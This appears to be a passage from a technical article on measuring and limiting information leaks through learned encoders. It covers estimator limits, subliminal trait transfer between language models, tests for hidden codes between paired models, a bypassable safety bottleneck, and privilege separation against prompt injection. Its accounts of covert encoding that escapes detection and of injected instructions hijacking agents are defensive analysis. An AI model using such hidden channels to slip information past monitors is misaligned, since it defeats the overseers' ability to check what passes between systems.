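| VIB's penalty | The average rate is low for inputs like those measured | Nothing, because the penalty can overstate the rate |
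| A lower bound on the rate | Nothing | The message carries at least that much information |
| An estimate that is not a bound, such as one from sorting outputs into bins | Nothing | Nothing |
| A probe for a named variable | This probe failed | The message contains information about the variable |

Only VIB's penalty can show that little gets through, and it does so only on average and only for a particular kind of input.

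### One submission in a thousand

Suppose the encoder sends a blank for 999 submissions out of 1,000 and copies 1,000 random bits from the remaining one into the message. The copied bits add 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 bit to the rate. The message also shows whether a submission is one of the rare ones, which adds h(0.001) = 0.011 bits. The rate is therefore about 1.01 bits, barely more than the 1 bit needed to mark a submission right or wrong, although the receiver sees a 1,000-bit extract from one submission in every thousand.

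A sample may also miss the rare submissions altogether. If the board measures the penalty on 1,000 submissions, there is a 37% chance that none of them triggers the copying, in which case the measured rate will be close to zero. According to *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018), if an event has a probability of at most 1/N, a sample of N cases misses it at least a quarter of the time. To reduce the risk of missing the copying to 5%, the board would need about 3,000 submissions. For a trigger that occurs once in a million submissions, it would need about 3 million.

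VIB computes a separate penalty for each submission before averaging, so the board can also look at the largest penalties. In this example, with a reference that matches the messages exactly, the penalty is 0.001 bits for a blank and 1,010 bits for a copied extract. The board would notice the problem in the individual values, provided that the sample included a copied extract. Asoodeh and Calmon warn that mutual information may not give a proper privacy guarantee, and they list stricter measures, some of which hold for every possible input.

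A low rate measured on one sample may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. Alemi and colleagues average the penalty over the training examples, so nothing in the loss restricts what the encoder does with other inputs. Suppose one number in the message has σ = 1 and a mean that depends on the essay's length, μ = (words − 500)/100. For essays of 400 to 600 words, the penalty is at most 0.72 bits. An essay of 3,000 words has a mean of 25 and a penalty of 451 bits, and the receiver can tell that it is unusual and roughly how long it is. If the sample contained no long essays, the measured rate does not reflect this.

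### Why lower bounds stay small

When an encoder has no simple formula for its noise, researchers often estimate the rate with a second neural network. The best-known method is the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, or MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its network gives a score f(x,z) to each pair of a submission and a message. Training raises the scores of real pairs and lowers those of shuffled pairs, in which the message comes from a different submission. For any scoring function,

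I(X;Z) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs),

with the information in nats.

The inequality holds for exact averages, but a sample can give a very different result. McAllester and Stratos point out that rare pairs can dominate the average of e^f. Suppose every real pair scores 30, and shuffled pairs score 0 except for one in a million, which also scores 30. With exact averages, the formula gives 13.8 nats. A sample of a few thousand shuffled pairs will almost certainly miss the rare ones and give 30. MINE can therefore overstate the rate as well as understate it, even though its formula is a lower bound. Belghazi's group had claimed that a moderate number of samples guarantees an accurate answer, but McAllester and Stratos found that the proof misapplied an inequality.

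They also proved a limit that applies to every method of this kind. Suppose a method produces a valid lower bound at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Then, for any sample of N ≥ 50 cases, its answer is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. This is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying a rate of 1,000 bits would take about 10^149 samples.

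The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. Suppose the board collects 1,000 submissions, all different, and each produces its own message. If only 50 million different submissions were possible, all equally likely, the rate could be no higher than 25.6 bits, but a sample of 1,000 would still contain a repeat only about 1% of the time. We can't tell this case from one with unlimited variety by looking at the sample, so a method that assumes nothing about the submissions can't show that the rate is much higher than 25.6 bits.

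Contrastive methods have a similar limit. In these methods, a network tries to pick out the submission that produced a message from K candidates. Even perfect success shows only that the message carries at least log₂ K bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 candidates. A message could contain the 4,900 bits of book text that Kuratov's group stored in a single vector, and all these lower bounds would still come out at a few dozen bits.

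The limit matters much less for a specific variable with few values, such as which school a candidate attended. If there are two equally common schools, this variable has 1 bit of entropy, and a few thousand labelled messages are enough to measure a probe's average loss accurately. Subtracting that loss from the entropy gives a lower bound on how much the messages reveal about the school, and the bound is far too low only if the probe is weak.

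For large values of mutual information, McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict a variable without the message and another to predict it with the message, then subtracting the second loss from the first. Both losses are too high by unknown amounts, so the difference can be wrong in either direction and can't certify anything. In their experiments, it was still more realistic than the lower bounds.

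Neural estimates can also be unstable. According to Asoodeh and Calmon, their variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information, and they can violate the data-processing inequality. A message might then appear to gain information about a submission as it passes through another network. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) calls existing sample-based estimators brittle and notes that their settings can affect researchers' conclusions.

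### When the adversary fails and a new probe succeeds

Adversarial training appears to have worked if the adversary, the network that the encoder learns to fool, ends up doing no better than chance. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) checked this with tweets. The tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and whether it had mentioned another user. The unwanted variables were the author's race, gender and age, each reduced to two categories. The race labels were another model's estimates, based on location and dialect. The categories were equally common and unrelated to the tasks, so chance accuracy was 50%.

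After 50 passes through the emoji data, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its messages. This classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, but it reached 56.0%. On messages from 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the figure was 59.7%. The other combinations gave similar results:

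| Task → unwanted variable | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji → race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention → race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention → gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention → age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's own accuracy suggested. One possible reason is that the adversary has to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step, while the new classifier is trained on a fixed one. That is probably not the whole explanation, because it didn't help to restart the adversary periodically or to let it train for a while without affecting the encoder. New classifiers also recovered the variables from the encoder's training tweets, so the encoder had not merely memorised how to remove them from those tweets. Elazar and Goldberg found some evidence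 that rare words were partly responsible. Such words appear too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal.

Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in some cases and made things worse in others. Using five adversaries at once reduced the accuracy of predicting race in the emoji task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task.

An accuracy of 56% proves a leak of only about 0.01 bits per tweet, but some tweets leaked much more than others. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times and found 946 tweets, out of roughly 10,000, on which at least nine of the ten new classifiers agreed. The classifiers were right about 776 of these, or 82%. Someone who writes "Naw im cool" is therefore much more exposed than the average suggests.

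Song and Shmatikov's experiments a year later, on other text and on photographs, also recovered attributes that adversarial training was supposed to have hidden.

### Information that only some receivers can use

How much a probe finds depends partly on what it can compute. Suppose the message consists of two random bits, and the candidate comes from the northern school if the bits match and from the southern school if they differ. The message fully identifies the school. But a logistic classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, does no better than guessing, because neither bit is informative on its own. A network with one small hidden layer can learn the rule and identify the school every time.

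The measure proposed in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* makes this precise. Xu and colleagues choose a family V of predictors, such as all logistic classifiers, and define the usable information about S as

(lowest average loss in V without the message) − (lowest average loss in V with the message).

In the two-bit example, this is 0 bits for logistic classifiers and 1 bit for the small networks. If the family V contains every possible predictor, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information. For a suitably limited family, Xu and colleagues proved that a moderate sample is enough for a reliable estimate. McAllester and Stratos's limit doesn't rule this out, because measuring what a limited family can use is a narrower problem. But the estimate applies only to receivers in that family, and the board may replace its marking model with a more capable one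 next year.

The receiver's existing knowledge can matter even more. Suppose the encoder sends 1 or 0 to indicate the school, but first flips a fair coin k and swaps the two values if it lands heads. The message alone is then independent of the school, so no probe that sees only the message can beat guessing, however powerful it is, but a receiver that knows k can read the school from every message. A fair test therefore has to give the probe everything the receiver will have, including its memory, other inputs and trained weights.

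### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Shared weights can help a model pick up information that outside tests miss. Cloud and colleagues described an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual steps:

1. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
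3. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. Hadley and Gultepe report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that Cloud's group asked other language models to find the trait in the data, and that none of the group's methods could detect it.

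Mathematically, a shared starting point makes this less mysterious. Let θ be the weights that both models start from and θ + Δ the weights of a teacher that acquired its trait through a small amount of training. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student starts at θ and takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is

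ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer, even if the prompts have nothing to do with cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

Experiments show that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models with known training histories. They counted a transfer when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a model without that preference.

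| What teacher and student shared | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance would rarely produce transfer in more than about 2% of the runs in the last row. The transfer between unrelated models contradicts Hadley and Gultepe's claim that the effect requires shared starting weights, although it was usually tiny. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

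Hadley and Gultepe's own experiment suggests that the code depends on arbitrary quirks of the network. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. Noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, carried the trait.

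The effect is also easy to miss. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on, and found that the strength of the transfer depended on the add-on's size and on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student trained with the model's default instructions answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when given them again, but only 12.9% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Someone who tested the student only without those instructions would have found almost no effect. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues later observed it with full training.

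Subliminal learning is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The lists must contain information about the teacher's preference, because the teacher chooses numbers slightly differently from an ordinary model. Each list may contain very little. But if the teacher writes the lists independently and each one carries 0.001 bits about its preference, 10,000 lists can carry up to 10 bits, enough to identify one trait among about a thousand. A low rate per message therefore gives limited protection against a receiver that trains on many messages about the same thing.

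For the board, the risk would be greatest if the encoder and the marking model were copies of the same language model and the marking model kept learning from the messages. A probe for that situation should start from the marking model's weights and train on the messages in the same way, because a probe that starts from random weights could miss information that the marking model would find.

### Rewriting the message

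If a message is supposed to be ordinary text, the board can test for a hidden code without knowing what the code conceals. Another model paraphrases each message, and the board compares how well the receiver does with the original and the paraphrase. If the receiver does much worse with the paraphrase, it was probably relying on something other than the meaning.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this test on a system they built at Anthropic. One language model receives an activation, the list of numbers inside another language model at one point in a text, and describes it in words. A second model gets only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The reward doesn't require the words to mean what they appear to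 mean, so the two models could develop a private code, much as jointly trained concept models do.

The researchers measured success by the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the score substantially, but these changes also remove content, so the lower scores are not clear evidence of a code.

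The researchers concluded that there was little sign of hidden encoding. They attribute this largely to first training both models on ordinary summaries. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. A penalty also discouraged the descriptions from drifting away from normal language. The researchers still think that enough training would probably produce a hidden code.

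Whether a code survives rewriting depends on which features of the text carry it. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier studies in which shuffling the numbers, or paraphrasing, destroyed the subliminal signal. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often each number occurred, and 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. A test that only reorders the numbers would miss a code based on their frequencies.

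Paraphrasing also preserves the choice of what to mention. The descriptions in the Anthropic study often made false claims, for example by naming a historical source that the text never mentioned. Deleting false claims related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, although the results were noisy. The second model can apparently use some statements that a human reader would dismiss as mistakes, and a faithful paraphrase keeps those statements.

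A small leak can also have little effect on the score. If a candidate's school accounts for 0.1% of an activation's variance, destroying a code for the school lowers the score by only 0.001, which is easy to overlook among the small drops that paraphrasing causes. To find out whether the school gets through, the board would still have to train a probe for it on both the original and the rewritten messages.

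## Which limits hold whatever the network has learned?

Limits set by the channel between the encoder and the receiver would hold even for an encoder trained to leak as much as possible, but only if every path from the input to the receiver passes through that channel. Probes and measured rates, by contrast, describe one trained encoder on one kind of input.

### When information can go round the bottleneck

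Suppose the examination board lets its encoder send one of four symbols, which carries at most 2 bits. An engineer then adds a skip connection, a link that copies an early layer's output directly to a later layer, because this makes the marks more accurate. The symbol still carries at most 2 bits, but the marking model may now get the whole submission through the skip connection. Information can also bypass the symbol through a second input, a shared memory or the time the encoder takes to answer.

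The board can look for such routes by fixing the message at one value and changing the submission. If the receiver's output changes, information is bypassing the bottleneck. If the output stays the same, that is weaker evidence that no such route exists, because it covers only the submissions the board tried.

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fails this test. The system has what the paper calls an information bottleneck halfway up Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. An encoder reads the hidden states from the lower layers and produces a code of one "safety bit" and some extra bits. The safety bit is 1 if the prompt looks safe and 0 if the model should refuse. During use, the program draws the extra bits at random, so only the safety bit depends on the prompt.

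If the upper layers received only this code, they would get at most one bit about each prompt and couldn't tell a question about France from one about photosynthesis. But the model gave the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" with ten different sets of random bits. It also scored 41.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 46.2% for the original model.

The information gets through because the block that reads the code also receives the hidden states, which it uses to weight the parts of the code. Blocks of this type usually also add the hidden states to their output, which would let that information bypass the code.

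Feng and colleagues also ran the model with the safety bit fixed at 1, so that the code contained no information about the prompt. The model still answered 95.2% of safe prompts and refused 39.0% of unsafe ones, close to the original model's 94.8% and 42.0%. The upper layers were therefore still distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones without using the safety bit.

The bit does work as a switch. When it was fixed at 0, the model refused everything. When the encoder set the bit, the model refused 99.5% of unsafe prompts but answered only about a third of the safe ones, which the test's designers had worded to resemble unsafe requests. The average success rate of attacks fell from 24.1% to 2.2%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck protects the model from prompts that manipulate its reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the encoder set the bit to 0 for nearly all of these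 prompts.

### How many bits a channel can carry

A message chosen from K possible codes carries at most log₂ K bits, because its entropy can't be higher than that. A sequence of n such messages carries at most n log₂ K bits. K has to count everything the receiver can distinguish. If the encoder answers exactly three yes-or-no questions, there are 8 possible messages and the limit is 3 bits. If it may stop after any number of answers from zero to three, there are 15 possible messages and the limit is about 3.9 bits.

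A message of real numbers has no such limit unless noise hides the later decimal places. Suppose the encoder produces a number M whose average square is at most P, and the channel adds Gaussian noise with variance N. The information that gets through is the entropy of the noisy number minus the entropy of the noise. For a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, so this difference is at most

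½ log₂(2πe(P + N)) − ½ log₂(2πeN) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

If the signal and the noise have equal power, each number carries at most half a bit, so a message of 64 numbers carries at most 32 bits. If the noise has a hundredth of the signal's power, the limit is 3.3 bits per number, or 213 bits in total.

Designers must enforce the cap outside the trained network, for example by shrinking any message that is too long before adding the noise. A variational information bottleneck has no such cap, because its encoder sets both the size of the numbers and the noise level. The noise must also be new each time and unpredictable to the receiver. A receiver that averages 100 noisy copies of one message reduces the noise variance to a hundredth, which raises the limit for 64 numbers from 32 bits to 213. If the encoder can send 100 different messages about the same submission, the limit is 3,200 bits.

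Some designers calculate the noise from the trained encoder instead. Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, study split inference, in which a phone runs the first layers of an image network and a server runs the rest. They note that training penalties alone give no provable protection against a server that tries to reconstruct the image. Their method removes the parts of the image that matter most to human vision, trains the first layers to suppress irrelevant information, and then adds Gaussian noise. One of the formulas they describe sets the noise's standard deviation to

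σ = √(Tr(JᵀJ) / (d · F)),

where J measures how strongly the message reacts to small changes in the input, d is the number of values in the input and F is the permitted leakage. If the encoder doubles every number in its message, σ doubles too, so it can't overpower the noise by sending larger numbers.

This guarantee holds only for the encoder that the designers analysed, so they must recalculate the noise if they retrain it. It also limits only how well an attacker can reconstruct the picture. Deng and colleagues treat a recognisable image, rather than a particular attribute, as the private information, so a server that can't reconstruct a face might still infer the person's gender.

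### Protecting every input

The limits in bits are averages. Two of the stricter measures on Asoodeh and Calmon's list, local differential privacy and maximal leakage, also cover rare cases.

An encoder satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and every message z,

p(z|x) ≤ e^ε · p(z|x′).

No message can then change the odds between two possible inputs by more than a factor of e^ε. The same limit holds for the odds between two schools, because each school corresponds to a mixture of possible inputs. With ε = ln 3, about 1.1, a receiver that starts with even odds can become at most 75% sure of the candidate's school. The limit holds for every submission, however unusual. The factors multiply across messages about the same submission, so after five messages the odds could reach 243 to 1.

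The definition protects the answer as strongly as it protects the school. If half the answers are right, a marking model that gets one message with ε = ln 3 can mark at most 75% of them correctly. Reaching 99% requires an ε of at least ln 99, about 4.6, and the guarantee would then also allow 99% certainty about the school. Deng and colleagues consider ordinary differential privacy unsuitable for split inference because it requires the messages for any two inputs to be hard to tell apart.

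Maximal leakage, a measure that Issa, Wagner and Kamath introduced, limits how much a message can help someone guess. In bits, it is

L = log₂ Σ_z max_x p(z|x),

where the maximum covers every possible input. For any secret about the input, reading the message multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 2^L. The reason is that p(z|s), the probability of a message given a secret s, is an average of p(z|x) over the inputs with that secret, so it can't exceed the largest p(z|x).

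A one-bit message has a maximal leakage of at most 1 bit, so it can raise the chance of naming the right one of eight equally likely candidates from one in eight to at most one in four. The encoder that copies 1,000 random bits from one submission in 1,000 has a rate of only 1.01 bits but a maximal leakage of about 1,000 bits, because maximal leakage depends on which inputs are possible, not on how common they are. Local differential privacy rules this encoder out at any ε, because the encoder can send a copied message for one input that it could never send for another.

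| Restriction | One message | n messages about the same input |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among K codes | at most log₂ K bits | at most n log₂ K bits |
| d capped numbers plus Gaussian noise | at most (d/2) log₂(1 + P/N) bits | at most n times as many bits |
| Local differential privacy | odds change by a factor of at most e^ε | by at most e^(nε) |
| Maximal leakage of L bits | chance of guessing a secret grows by a factor of at most 2^L | by at most 2^(nL), if the noise is independent |

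### One bit can be the wrong bit

None of these restrictions determines what the message is about, so an encoder limited to one bit can still use that bit to encode the school instead of the answer.

Linear concept erasure instead targets one named variable, without limiting the amount of information. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) changes the messages as little as possible while making the average message the same for every value of S. If northern and southern candidates' messages average +1 and −1 in the direction that separates them, LEACE gives both groups the same average. No linear predictor of S can then achieve a lower average log-loss than one that ignores the message. This result is exact and doesn't depend on how well anyone trained a probe.

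LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover receivers that can compute more than linear functions. When a candidate's school is encoded in whether two random bits match, both groups already average 0.5 in each position, so LEACE leaves the messages unchanged and a small neural network can still read the school from them. LEACE also needs labels for the school, and its guarantee applies only to the data used to calculate the averages. If next year's candidates have different averages, even a linear receiver may recover some information about the school.

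### Can a narrow channel separate words from voices?

Speech is a good test of whether a tight channel makes an encoder drop the right information. A recording contains both the words and the speaker's voice, and researchers have spent years trying to pass on the words without the voice.

In *AUTOVC*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built a system that makes one person's recording sound like someone else. A content encoder compresses the recording, and a decoder rebuilds it from the compressed message and a separate description of the speaker's voice. In training, that description comes from the same speaker, so the decoder already has the voice information. An encoder with little capacity therefore does better to use that capacity for the words. To convert a recording, the user supplies a description of another speaker's voice.

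The study compared three bottleneck sizes and trained a classifier to identify which of 40 speakers had produced each message. Guessing would be right about 2.5% of the time.

| Bottleneck | Numbers per second of speech | Reconstruction error | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| Tuned | 125 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Too wide | 4,000 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

The tuned version removed most of what this classifier could use. In a separate comparison with 20 speakers, the classifier identified the speaker from the tuned messages 14.2% of the time, compared with 45.1% for an earlier system with adversarial training. But the widest version also lacked one of the training losses, so width may not explain the whole difference between it and the tuned version. The classifier was also tested on its own training data, where a powerful network could have memorised many of the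 answers, so its low score may partly reflect a weak probe.

The numbers in these messages have no added noise, so the messages' width doesn't limit how many bits they can carry. Qian and colleagues prove a theorem about the ideal width, but it does little to limit what the messages reveal about the speaker's identity. One step of the proof shows that the leak about the speaker, divided by the number of time steps in the recording, tends to zero as recordings get longer. For a fixed list of speakers, this is true of any encoder, because identifying one of 40 people, for example, never takes more than 5.3 bits. The theorem also allows T^(2/3) spare numbers in a recording of T steps. A 16-second recording has 1,000 steps and so 100 spare numbers, which is more than enough to identify the speaker.

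### What a small codebook changed

The features of a network trained to recognise speech sounds can still carry the speaker's identity. *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?* (Champion, Jouvet and Larcher, 2022) reports that Shamsabadi and colleagues identified the right speaker out of 921 with 96.8% accuracy from the recogniser's features in a standard voice-disguising system. Many such systems take the spoken message from a recogniser on the assumption that it ignores who is speaking, and *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) notes that poor separation of the two directly weakens them.

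Champion and colleagues restricted the features with a codebook, a short list of learned vectors. At each time step, the network replaces its 256 numbers with the nearest vector in the codebook, so the features become a sequence of codebook entries. Training adjusts the entries and the network together, and the recognition loss favours entries that distinguish speech sounds.

They measured privacy by training an attacker on disguised speech to decide whether two recordings came from the same person. The equal error rate is the attacker's error rate when it misses true matches as often as it accepts false ones. Guessing gives 50%, so higher is better for privacy. The word error rate shows how many mistakes a speech recogniser makes on the disguised recordings. These are the results on VCTK, a set of recordings of English speakers:

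| System | Equal error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Standard system from the 2022 VoicePrivacy Challenge | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| Smaller recogniser, no codebook | 10.8% | 19.1% |
| Smaller recogniser, 256 codes | 22.9% | 24.1% |
| Smaller recogniser, 64 codes | 30.0% | 29.1% |
| Larger recogniser, no codebook | 12.1% | 7.8% |
| Larger recogniser, 48 codes | 28.0% | 10.0% |
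| Larger recogniser, 48 codes and noisy pitch | 40.8% | 10.3% |

Codebooks with fewer codes hid the speaker's identity better. With the smaller recogniser, they also made word recognition less accurate, a trade-off that *Privacy-Preserving Speech Representation Learning using Vector Quantization* (2022) had already described. The larger recogniser, trained on 24,100 hours of unlabelled speech, lost much less accuracy. A good encoder can apparently represent the words with a few codes, which leaves less room for information about the voice.

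The last row shows the effect of a second path. The system sent the speaker's pitch separately, so the codebook did not restrict it. Adding noise to the pitch raised the equal error rate from 28.0% to 40.8% and barely affected the words. The noise was 15 decibels weaker than the signal, which still allows up to 2.5 bits per pitch value. On LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, the same system reached an equal error rate of only 23.4%. Champion and colleagues add that this kind of noise makes speech less natural and harder for people to understand.

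The codebook imposes a hard limit, since a choice among 48 codes carries at most 5.6 bits. But two codes have 2,304 combinations, more than enough to identify one of 921 speakers, and a recording contains many codes. To keep the chance of identifying one of 921 equally likely speakers below 10%, the maximal leakage from the whole recording could be at most 6.5 bits. That is about as much as a single code carries, and too little for a useful recording of speech. Any protection beyond the hard limit depends on what the network has learned to put in the codes, which researchers can only test with attackers.

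### Stronger attackers

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 edition of a competition to disguise voices. Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems, and two of the organisers' six baselines used codebooks like Champion's. The systems had to preserve the words and, for the first time, the speaker's emotional state. Preserving emotion makes the task harder because more information about how someone speaks has to pass through the system.

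The official attacker used a copy of the anonymisation system to disguise 104,014 recordings of 921 people, then trained on them to recognise speakers. The organisers called this the strongest attack model known at the time. They ranked the anonymisation systems in categories that required equal error rates of at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%.

A follow-up competition asked teams to build better attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best ones cut the equal error rate by 25% to 44% relative to the organisers' attacker. A system that had scored 40% would fall to between 22% and 30%. The recordings hadn't changed, so the original scores had overstated how well the systems hid the speakers.

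Identifying information can get through by routes that are easy to overlook. One baseline in the 2024 challenge converted speech into a phonetic transcription and synthesised speech in a new voice from it. It randomly changed the pitch and loudness of each sound but kept the original durations, which may reveal the speaker's rhythm. The words can also identify someone who mentions a name or an address, and the challenge didn't try to hide what was said.

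### Letting one language model send another only a number

Designers can also decide in advance what a message can contain, as with the tick boxes on an examination form. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read. For example, a product review might tell a shopping agent to buy something else.

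Jacob and colleagues use two agents in their systems. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but can't take consequential actions, which are left to a privileged agent that never reads the text. Earlier designs let nothing from the untrusted text reach the privileged agent, so they couldn't handle tasks that depend on what the text says. In the newer systems, the quarantined agent can send the privileged agent whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list of phrases that the designer has checked. It can also store text for the user to read, as long as the privileged agent can't see it.

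They built three agents this way. The shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The scheduling agent receives a list of times chosen from fixed slots. The bug-fixing agent receives a type of bug and the file and line numbers where the bug may be.

| Agent | Tasks completed, without → with the restriction | Successful injections, without → with |
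|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The first two agents lost no performance because a few numbers contain what they need. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes because the wording of a bug report often explains what is wrong. Jacob and colleagues also needed a lot of testing to find a suitable format for this agent. A task that depends on the exact wording of untrusted text, such as answering an argument in an email, would be harder still to reduce to numbers and fixed choices.

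The design guarantees that no sentence written by an attacker reaches the privileged agent, but it doesn't tightly limit the number of bits that do. Two scores from 0 to 10 allow 121 combinations, or 6.9 bits per review, but an unrestricted whole number can be long enough to encode a page of text. Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't contain an instruction, but this assumes that the receiver won't decode the number into text. They limit the length of lists to prevent such encoding, and a designer could also set a range for every number, as they did for the review scores.

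The guarantee also depends on restricting every path by which untrusted text can reach the agent. The shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page directly, so a dishonest seller could put instructions in the description. The scheduling agent copies the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar without reading it, but could read it there when arranging later meetings unless the system keeps it hidden. The tests covered one email thread at a time, so they wouldn't have revealed this.

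Well-formed messages can also be false. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the quarantined agent into sending wrong information. In the bug-fixing system, a model that has read the untrusted report chooses one of three repair plans and sends only its number. That number carries at most 1.6 bits, but it determines which plan the privileged agent follows.

The shopping agent has some protection against false scores because it uses the median across all reviews. One dishonest review among many would barely change the median, but an attacker who wrote more than half of the reviews could set it. The 0% result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker tried to change the scores, because the injected text in the test was an instruction to leave the page.
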